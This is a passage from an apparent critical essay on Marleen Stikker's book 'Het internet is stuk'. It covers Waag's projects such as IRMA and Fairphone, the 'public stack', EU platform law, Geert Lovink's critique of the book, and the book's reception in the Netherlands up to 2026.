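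Waag then ran a Digital Identity Lab with the interior ministry and the association of Dutch municipalities, which began by asking what identity means to people. Staff took a board game in which players pay with their personal data onto the street, and a mock casino into the city's nightlife, so that people with no interest in computing could feel what was at stake. This led to two requirements: people should leave no data trails, and they should control who receives which data.

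Stikker next proposes a public workshop for prototypes in The Hague's central station, next to the ministries and parliament, where residents, designers, officials and artists would build and test technology together (p. 203). They would share the results publicly, and others could inspect, repair and change anything with an open design. She would pay for the workshop with a few per cent of the government's innovation fund. After a driver hit her in the dark, Debby Marchena, who is partially sighted, used Waag's own workshop to design a white cane that lights up, and she shared the design for others to use (pp. 214–215).

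For digital identity, Stikker favours IRMA ("I Reveal My Attributes"), which Bart Jacobs developed at Radboud University. Users keep separate facts about themselves in an app and choose which to show. To order a drink, for example, they can prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. In 2019 IRMA was still mostly at the trial stage, and Stikker wanted the government to make it the standard. It is now called Yivi, and a 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital wallet with this kind of selective disclosure by the end of 2026. European lawmakers didn't get the idea from her, but it is one of her demands that has come closest to being met.

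### Rules for sharing a meadow

Stikker wants an economy that relies more on cooperation, and uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperating is in people's own interest (pp. 173–174). In her version, two suspects each get two years if both stay silent and three if both accuse the other. If only one accuses, he gets one year and the other gets four. She concludes that the best strategy is to trust the other, but with these numbers a suspect always gets a shorter sentence by accusing. He gets one year instead of two if the other stays silent, and three instead of four if the other accuses him. Trust is the better strategy only when the two meet repeatedly and can punish betrayal, as in the "tit for tat" strategy she mentions next.

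Stikker's case for the commons rests on rules more than on trust. She takes them from Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources (pp. 175–177). In 1517, for example, a Swiss village let villagers graze only as many cows on the common meadow as they could feed through the winter from their own land. Ostrom found that such arrangements last when it is clear who belongs, the users help write the rules, they can punish offenders and settle disputes cheaply, and the authorities recognise their right to manage the resource.

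Stikker applies this to shared bicycles (pp. 179–180). At present the rental company's app collects the rider's data. Under her proposal, local shops would own the bicycles, rent them out and get the money, but receive no customer data. The riders' accounts would belong to a separate platform, where the people concerned would vote on the rules. The city could use the data to study traffic and the police could officially request it, but nobody could sell it. Cities could force companies to join by making it a condition of their permits.

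The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 contains part of this idea, since it forbids companies that broker data between others to use the data for their own purposes. Stikker doesn't say who would run the servers, or what happens if the riders want to refuse the police access to the data. The members of a city-wide platform will also mostly never meet, so they can't check on each other as easily as villagers who can count the cows on a shared pasture. And data don't run out as grass does, so the danger is that someone misuses them or that nobody pays for upkeep.

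She also distinguishes platform cooperatives from platform corporations (p. 147). A cooperative returns its profits to its users and so to the city, while a corporation such as Uber uses outside capital to take over a market and gives nothing back to the local economy. She therefore wanted cooperatives, not Uber, on Amsterdam's economic board. The distinction is useful, but she names no cooperative of any size in that passage. CoopCycle is one example, a federation of bicycle couriers whose software licence allows only cooperatives to use the code commercially. It is tiny compared with Uber Eats, partly because a cooperative can't raise money to grow by selling control to investors.

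For funding, Stikker suggests member-owned banks, crowdfunding, charitable foundations and "social impact bonds", which repay investors from the public money a project saves (pp. 189–193). She also thinks publicly funded research should belong to the commons. Her most hopeful example is Next Generation Internet, an EU programme worth 1.5 billion euros, though by her figures that was about 1.5 per cent of Europe's coming research budget (p. 195).

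### The layers of the public stack

Engineers call the layers of technology behind a digital service a "stack". Stikker compares it to a layer cake, which tastes bad if any one layer has failed (p. 224). Her "public stack" starts with questions that engineers usually leave out (pp. 224–233). From the bottom up, it looks like this:

| Layer | What people have to settle | Example from the book |
|---|---|---|
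| Public values | What the technology is for | Human rights |
| Governance | Who takes part and who decides | A seat for everyone affected |
| Business model | How the makers earn their money | Serving society before shareholders |
| Resources and labour | Where materials come from and how workers live | Fairphone |
| Infrastructure | Which networks carry the data | The Things Network, for simple sensors |
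| Protocols | How data travel between machines | SCION, which sends data along secure paths |
| Hardware | What the machine does, and whether anyone can check | Purism's laptops |
| Operating system | What controls the machine and its apps | PureOS |
| Services | Where data are stored and how people identify themselves | Solid's personal data vaults, IRMA |
| Applications | What the user sees | Nextcloud, Mastodon |

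A diagram from Waag's *Public Stack Summit* (2018) compares three kinds of stack. In the private stack, the market runs closed technology and treats people as consumers. In the state stack, the government runs closed technology and treats people as subjects. In the public stack, the technology is open, a commons replaces the market and the state, and people are citizens. Waag's *Public Stack visual* groups the layers into values, design process, technology and the position of people. A revised version is the framework for Waag's *Research Agenda 25-28* (2026).

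The list is useful for asking awkward questions, and Stikker could have applied it more to her own recommendations. She praises Brave, a browser that blocks advertisements and trackers (p. 230). But Brave's early investors included Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, whom she calls "notorious" ten pages earlier. Waag defines a private stack as one based on the interests and revenue model of a limited group, such as investors. By that definition, Brave belongs in the private stack, even though it protects its users' privacy better than most browsers.

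### Fairphone

Fairphone began in 2010 as a campaign by Waag and the charity ActionAid to make people think about what is in their phones (pp. 210–213). Bas van Abel, then Waag's creative director, took a smartphone apart to see how it was made. Some of the tin, gold and coltan in such phones came from Congolese mines, where children often dug and the army used the proceeds to buy weapons. After visiting Congo, the team decided to make a fairer phone. Waag, a foundation with a public mission, couldn't take commercial risks, so Fairphone became a separate company.

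The team wanted owners to be able to repair the phone. The first model was based on an existing design, but was easy to open and had a replaceable battery. Owners could take the second apart completely and replace parts such as the camera. The team also found fairer sources for some materials and agreed on better working conditions with the factory. Asked whether the phone was entirely fair, van Abel said that would take world peace (p. 167). The team couldn't trace everything, because suppliers bought half-finished parts from other suppliers.

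The phone is now a modest success. According to Fairphone's *Annual Report 2025*, the company sold 145,259 phones that year, and revenue rose by 35 per cent to 73.3 million euros. The repair site iFixit gave the latest model ten out of ten for repairability, and just over half the phone's weight is fair or recycled material. Android Authority reports that 78 per cent of its early buyers were new to the brand. In the first half of 2026 the company sold 74 per cent more phones than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Fairphone starts series C round to raise EUR 50 mln* (2026).

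Fairphone reports that the final assembly of its main products uses none of the 24 hazardous chemicals it treats as priorities. But not everyone can afford the phone. The updated model costs 649 euros (Telecompaper, *Fairphone updates Gen 6 phone with more memory, new processor*, 2026), and Stikker herself complains that only a small part of the population can afford digital protection (pp. 165–166).

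Fairphone is still financially fragile. It lost 2.1 million euros in 2025, and by the end of that year its accumulated losses had used up the 41 million euros that shareholders had paid in. Management expects the company to survive, but only if it keeps raising money, and in 2026 it set out to raise at least 50 million euros more. Demand for AI has also made memory scarce, and memory now makes up 60 per cent of Fairphone's materials cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

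Fairphone shows that people will buy a repairable phone, but not that its maker can do without investors, which Stikker hopes for elsewhere. The company is neither a commons nor a cooperative, and its phones come with Google's Android as standard. Measured by the public stack, Fairphone does well on materials and repair but much less well on ownership.

Van Abel wanted to start a movement, but he never expected to replace the industry and thought the big manufacturers would have to do the rest (p. 213). Fewer than one in 8,000 of the smartphones sold worldwide in 2025 was a Fairphone. But since June 2025 EU law has required makers of new smartphones to supply important spare parts for seven years, and software updates for at least five, after they stop selling a model. Fairphone's phones made it harder for manufacturers to claim that such long support was impossible, though nobody has shown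 that the company brought the law about.

### Keeping bank data in the bank

Stikker's proposal for bank data is stricter than anything in the public stack. Under PSD2, the EU's payment law, banks must give a customer's account data to other companies if the customer agrees. The law's supporters said this would end the banks' unfair advantage over newcomers, but Stikker replies that customers can't foresee what they are agreeing to. She would have required banks to keep customers' data separate from the financial services they want to sell, and would have forbidden anyone to share the data for commercial purposes, inside or outside the bank (pp. 111–112).

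Her objection to consent is sound, but the ban goes too far. It would rule out budgeting apps that people choose to use, and make it harder for a customer to take her financial history to a competitor. In Britain, which has similar access rules, such services had about 15 million users by 2025. The ban also fits badly with IRMA and Solid, since both rely on people deciding what to disclose. A better rule, modelled on IRMA, would let a landlord learn that a tenant earns enough for the rent without seeing what she spends at the chemist's. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed in 2023 to extend access to savings, investments, pensions and some insurance.

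### What she asked for and what European law requires

Stikker's motto for governments is "protect, regulate, forbid, fine" (p. 236). In 2019 she thought Europe had enough privacy rules but too few people to enforce them (p. 238). She also liked US senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up the largest platforms, which would have separated Facebook from WhatsApp and Instagram (pp. 242–243).

The EU has since passed two laws that meet some of her demands. The Digital Markets Act has applied to the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", since March 2024. They may not combine personal data from their different services without consent, and they must let users take their data elsewhere. WhatsApp and Messenger must also let rival messaging services connect to them. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data,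 which supports Stikker's doubts about the value of online consent.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and fundamental rights, pay for independent audits, open data to researchers and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. It also bans advertising on online platforms that targets people by profiling their religion, health or sexuality, or that targets children by any profiling.

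These laws go well beyond the regulation in place when Stikker wrote in 2019, but they regulate private platforms rather than replace them. The Digital Markets Act allows the Commission to force a company to sell parts of its business only after repeated violations. Neither law funds a public alternative or bans trade in personal data, which Stikker compares to selling a kidney (p. 223). She also wanted governments to consider a halt to new data centres because of their effect on the climate (pp. 244–245). In 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

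Cities have also gained help enforcing their limits on holiday rentals. Amsterdam once limited these rentals to 30 days a year. When Airbnb didn't put the limit on its website, the city could do little except press for the company's suspension from a business council (p. 196). Since May 2026, an EU regulation has required rental platforms to randomly check registration numbers and send booking data to the authorities.

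Stikker also wants designers and system administrators to refuse harmful work, as Google employees did in 2018 when they resigned over a project to equip military drones with AI (pp. 220–222). Public institutions should buy only open software and hardware, and schools should stop using Google's services. Citizens should learn how their devices work, and feel as ashamed of using Facebook as some do of flying. For those who want to start, Waag's *Samen repareren we het internet* ("Together we repair the internet", 2023) offered a Dutch online course for 79 euros.

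### Friends, governments and tired volunteers

Changing social networks, unlike changing an email address, takes more than one person. Stikker concedes that replacing Facebook is harder than replacing Google's apps (p. 233). She suggests persuading friends and colleagues to move together, for instance to a group on the messaging app Signal. She also likes Indieweb, whose members publish on their own sites and post only a notice on the big platforms, so that they keep their audience (pp. 228–229).

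Mastodon's history suggests that persuading people to leave the large platforms isn't enough. Mastodon had 2.2 million users when Stikker wrote the book. Its monthly active users rose to about 2.5 million after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, but fell below a million by 2025. Many people who had a reason to leave Twitter and an alternative to it still went back to where their friends were. Requiring Facebook to exchange posts with other networks would help more, but the Digital Markets Act imposes that kind of requirement only on messaging.

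State influence is a harder problem for Stikker, because she wants public money for these repairs but also accuses governments of spying, and she has no direct answer to it. Her best evidence that a project can take public money without submitting to state control is the Digital City, which accepted government grants and still told the police to come back with a warrant. But she also describes the *erfgooiers*, farmers who had shared land near Hilversum since the thirteenth century. Their association dissolved in 1971, when the municipality claimed the land for housing (p. 175). Ostrom's condition that authorities must recognise a commons would protect against this if it were law, but Stikker doesn't say how to write such a law.

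Governments can also do harm by withdrawing their support. In 2024 free-software groups protested because the Commission had left Next Generation Internet out of its draft research programme for 2025. In a later abstract, Stikker writes that Europe's democracies "need to have" digital public spaces, and that governments share responsibility for them with universities and civic groups. If they also shared the funding, such projects would be less vulnerable to one funder pulling out.

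Stikker uses Linux, the free operating system that runs more than half of the world's internet servers, as her example of how a commons can be maintained (pp. 182–183). She notes that anyone may use the code and that companies earn money by selling services around it. But Intel, Google and other large firms also pay many of the programmers who write Linux, so the most successful digital commons depends partly on the companies she wants to rein in.

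Smaller projects often have no such patrons. Stikker says that many developers can spot and fix problems when code is readable (p. 185), but that only works if some of them actually read it. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a back door in xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. One overworked volunteer had maintained it for years, until a stranger offered to help, won his trust and added the back door. Freund noticed only because his logins were taking half a second too long. Since 2022 the German government has paid programmers to maintain such software through its Sovereign Tech Fund. Stikker also asks for public spending, but mostly to build new things.

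## How the book was received in the Netherlands

*Het internet is stuk* grew out of Stikker's appearance on *Zomergasten* ("Summer guests") on 12 August 2018. The broadcaster VPRO had shown the programme live on Sunday evenings since 1988. Guests chose film and television clips and discussed them with the presenter, who in 2018 was Janine Abbring. In Waag's *Marleen Stikker guest at VPRO Zomergasten*, Stikker said her central question was "whether we can still determine our future ourselves".

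Some of the book's subjects already appeared in the clips Stikker gathered for *Zomergasten* in 2018. Waag's *Zomergasten #3 2018 met Marleen Stikker* (2018) lists the clips that were not shown. They include *Terms and Conditions May Apply*, a documentary about the agreements people accept without reading, and a clip about building a toaster from scratch. Unread agreements and devices whose inner workings nobody can see both became subjects of the book. About half a dozen of the other unused clips were about art in zero gravity.

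The slogan "The internet is broken" is older than the book. Waag's *Let's fix the internet in nrc•next* quotes an earlier newspaper article by Laura Wismans, which attributes this opinion to a group of activists and scientists. In the article, Stikker spoke about an initiative called "Let's fix the internet". The article's first complaint is that governments and secret services abuse the internet, and the dominant platforms come second. In the book, Stikker gives the companies much more of the blame.

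The Amsterdam publisher De Geus released the book in 2019, and an audiobook followed in 2020. The audiobook service Storytel shows a rating of 4.6, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people rated it.

### A review and a prize

*Privacy & Informatie*, a Dutch journal on privacy law, reviewed the book in June 2020 (pp. 116–118). The University of Amsterdam's catalogue lists the review as *Bespreking van* (2020) ("Review of") but doesn't include the reviewer's name or verdict. The review at least shows that the book reached specialists in privacy law, where Stikker wanted stricter enforcement.

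A few years later, a reader called RexLegendi mentioned Stikker's book in *Digital warfare at a glance*, a review of a book on hacking by the journalist Huib Modderkolk. RexLegendi had read the two books one right after the other and wrote that together they "paint an intriguing picture" of the dangers of digital technology. The remark is friendly but doesn't engage with Stikker's argument.

Stikker also won the Felipe Rodriguez Award in 2019. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Amsterdamse Iconen Marleen Stikker*, she received it for her positive contribution to privacy and free communication online, so it honoured her work in general rather than the book. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom gives the award and named it after a co-founder of the access provider XS4ALL. Because the prize came from a movement that Stikker had helped to start, it is weak evidence that she had persuaded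 anyone outside it.

### Lovink's change of mind

Stikker's old ally Geert Lovink, a media theorist who was involved in the Digital City and co-founded the Nettime mailing list, made the most serious challenge to the book's claim that the internet can be repaired. In November 2022 the University of Amsterdam published an interview with him about his new essay, *Extinction Internet*. According to the article, he had always worked from the view that the internet is broken but can and must be fixed, which is also the argument of Stikker's book. He had begun to doubt this view in the previous six months. The Digital City's founders had hoped for a network that citizens would maintain themselves, but Lovink now said, "We lost that battle in spectacular fashion."

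Earlier that year, Lovink still proposed ways to repair the internet, most of which Stikker could have endorsed. The bookseller Standaard Boekhandel's description of Lovink's book *Stuck on the Platform* lists campaigning to break up monopoly platforms, rebuilding the internet as public infrastructure, and removing certain corporations from the bodies that govern it.

But Verhagen (2022) reports in *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd*, an article for the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, that by August Lovink no longer believed consumers could bring about large changes. He said every attempt to do so through individual behaviour had failed. He also thought that critical books about the internet, which would include Stikker's, had so far had little effect, and he found this humbling.

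In November he was more pessimistic. He said the internet was heading for a point of no return, after which nobody could control the harm. Users, he said, were already suffering from anxiety, poorer short-term memory and scattered attention. They could also lose work or friends over an opinion they had posted, and he saw signs that people were posting their opinions less. He expected that they might one day be refused travel, a mortgage or insurance because of what they did online, and that they would eventually turn away from technology. He also warned that climate emergencies or war could cut off the electricity the internet runs on, and pointed out that a year earlier nobody in the Netherlands had imagined being without gas.

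Good evidence supports some of this. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved slightly, and many used Facebook less afterwards. So the psychological harm seems real but small on average, and people can cut down. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Snowden's revelations, which fits Lovink's claim that people who feel watched become cautious.

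His examples are more uneven. He said that people in China can't board a train if they have a "wrong" opinion, but the blacklists that keep people off fast trains are mainly for those who have ignored a court judgment, usually over a debt. His example of the United States requiring visa applicants to share their social media profiles has become stronger, because since June 2025 it has also told student visa applicants to make those profiles public.

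Lovink was probably wrong to take Mark Zuckerberg's move into virtual worlds as a sign that the industry knew social media was finished. Meta still earned about $160 billion of its $164.5 billion revenue from advertising in 2024. People have not yet turned away from the internet either. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that the number of users rose from 5.3 billion in 2022 to 6 billion in 2025. These figures are evidence against Lovink's prediction, but they don't refute it, because he gave no date.

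### Polluted land or a changed climate

In *Open the black box* (2020), an essay for the association of Dutch municipalities, Stikker had already made a comparison that could serve as an answer. She calls the internet of 1994 a green field, where everything was still possible, and writes that it has since become a brown field, like a planet on which people have already destroyed a great deal. Planners use "brownfield" for land that earlier owners built on and often polluted. Cleaning it is expensive, and somebody has to decide who pays, but people can build on it again.

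Lovink compares the internet to the climate, where he says the emergencies have gone "beyond repair". Stikker's image of repair seems to fit the internet's software, contracts and ownership better, because a parliament can change what a company may do with data, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries whatever a parliament decides. Lovink's comparison may suit habits better, since nobody knows how easily a generation would recover lost attention or memory. But he doesn't say how to recognise the point of no return, so it is hard to judge whether the internet has passed it.

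One of Lovink's own examples also supports Stikker's argument. He saw a turning point in Zeewolde, a Dutch town where residents asked why their green electricity should power a data centre for Facebook. Meta dropped the plan in 2022, after local opponents had won the municipal election. Voting is closer to Stikker's kind of repair than to Lovink's retreat. The timing of his essay also weakens his case, because he dismissed repair before anyone had enforced the EU's two big platform laws, which entered into force the same month the essay appeared. Their effects so far are mixed.

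Lovink's argument about individual behaviour is stronger. Stikker's advice to leave platforms together with friends has the same weakness as the campaigns he gave up on, as shown by the people who moved to Mastodon and gradually returned to their old platforms. She can reply that she also asked for laws and public spending, but that would make the easy steps in her book less important than she suggests.

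Stikker and Lovink may agree more about what to do next than their titles suggest. Lovink's *Extinction internet* declares on its back cover that "adaptation is no longer an option", then urges readers to join a "platform exodus" and asks for tools that redistribute value. Most people who leave a platform will want an alternative, which Stikker has spent her career trying to build. Their main disagreement is about how much internet there should be. Lovink asks why the Dutch need to operate every bridge remotely, and what the gain in efficiency is worth. Stikker mostly asks who controls such a system, but running a bridge on open software would not let it open when the network is down.

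### Careless users

On 23 November 2020 the University of Twente held a lunchtime event with Stikker. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who holds that people and technologies together shape what people do, moderated it. In their announcement, the organisers asked whether the technology giants were the main culprits or whether people should also look critically at their own "lazy and careless surfing behavior". The announcement does not include Stikker's answer.

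Stikker had invited this response. Waag still promotes the book with the line "We broke the internet ourselves" and says that people allowed companies to bug and follow them.

Research since then suggests that carelessness explains rather little. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted, on average, 59 dollars to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of 28 dollars for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. A student who would pay to be rid of an app but still uses it every day is there because the others are, not because she is lazy.

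Data collection is different because one person can refuse it without losing her friends, and users do seem to care about it when asked plainly. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of the refusal rate vary, but most people said no. Many of them had presumably accepted tracking for years, when the choice was buried in a settings menu or a long agreement.

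This supports Stikker's case against the companies and weakens her slogan. "We" can repair the internet together without "we" having broken it.

### A course and a free book

Waag turned the book's message into a Dutch course on repairing the internet. Waag's *Online course* (2023) announces that the course starts on 6 April of that year. The course description follows the book closely, from the dominance of a handful of companies to the promise that people can overcome it.

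The free edition followed for Waag's thirtieth anniversary. Stikker had already promised a later Creative Commons text online in the 2019 colophon. Waag chose a licence that lets anyone copy, translate, adapt or even sell the book, provided they credit her and share their versions on the same terms. She had called for this kind of sharing in the book, and she applied it to her own work while the publisher's paperback was still on sale.

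The course and the free text show that Waag kept promoting the book for years, but Waag's pages give no figures for enrolments or downloads.

### From the book to the debate on American technology

In 2022, Dutch politicians showed little sign of having absorbed such arguments. Rudy van Belkom, who runs a Dutch foundation for technology foresight and had written his own book on a better internet, complained to Verhagen that the latest online voting guide contained no statements about technology. The subject was also almost absent from the parties' programmes. Those parties campaigned in March 2021, about a year and a half after Stikker's book came out.

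By 2026 the country's dependence on American suppliers had become a public issue, and Stikker regularly spoke about it. In the podcast *We kunnen ons ontworstelen aan de almacht van big tech*, the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money asked her how to get rid of Microsoft and which social media people can still use. According to the summary, she never became despondent and now sees things slowly changing, because "we" have our backs to the wall. If she is right about the cause, outside pressure started a change that decades of warnings, including her own, had not.

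The podcast's summary doesn't mention *Het internet is stuk*, but the debating centre Pakhuis de Zwijger mentions it in its announcement of an evening with Stikker on 20 October 2026. The announcement also lists her as a board member of the government's advisory council on science, technology and innovation, and of PublicSpaces, a coalition that wants an internet without commercial platforms. Positions like these give her a way to influence policy whether or not people have read the book.

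Her most concrete contribution to the debate is Oso.social, a social network that Waag hopes to open in early 2027. The journalist Peter Olsthoorn describes it in Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*. The software is open, the data are to stay in Europe, and a German company will host them at first. The editors of the newspaper *Trouw* have joined a trial with about 150 readers to learn how they could use the network to spread their journalism. The article also covers a bill against addictive algorithms that the MP Barbara Kathmann has announced. Olsthoorn presents both as Dutch resistance to big technology companies but doesn't say that Stikker or her book inspired the bill.

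Olsthoorn disputes that Waag is a leading European research institute, and reports that it received 4.4 million euros in subsidies in 2025, up from 3.6 million the year before. He says much of this goes on high salaries, and puts Stikker's pay at 152,000 euros a year, which is far below the 246,000 euros that Dutch law allowed for public-sector executives in 2025. He gives salary figures only for the directors, though, and three people paid at her level would cost about a tenth of the subsidy.

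His examples of earlier networks are more worrying for her. Bart Jacobs, who developed IRMA, spent five years on the technology for PubHubs, a Dutch network with strong privacy protection, but hardly anyone has shown interest. Hyves, once the largest Dutch social network, returned in 2026 and grew fast, but couldn't sustain that growth.

Oso.social has one advantage over both, which is that its members won't have to persuade all their friends to move first. It runs on the AT Protocol, which many applications share and nobody owns, so members should be able to follow people on Bluesky, a network with more than 40 million registered accounts. But Bluesky is an American company, and until Waag has its own moderators, Oso.social will rely on Bluesky's service to flag illegal posts.
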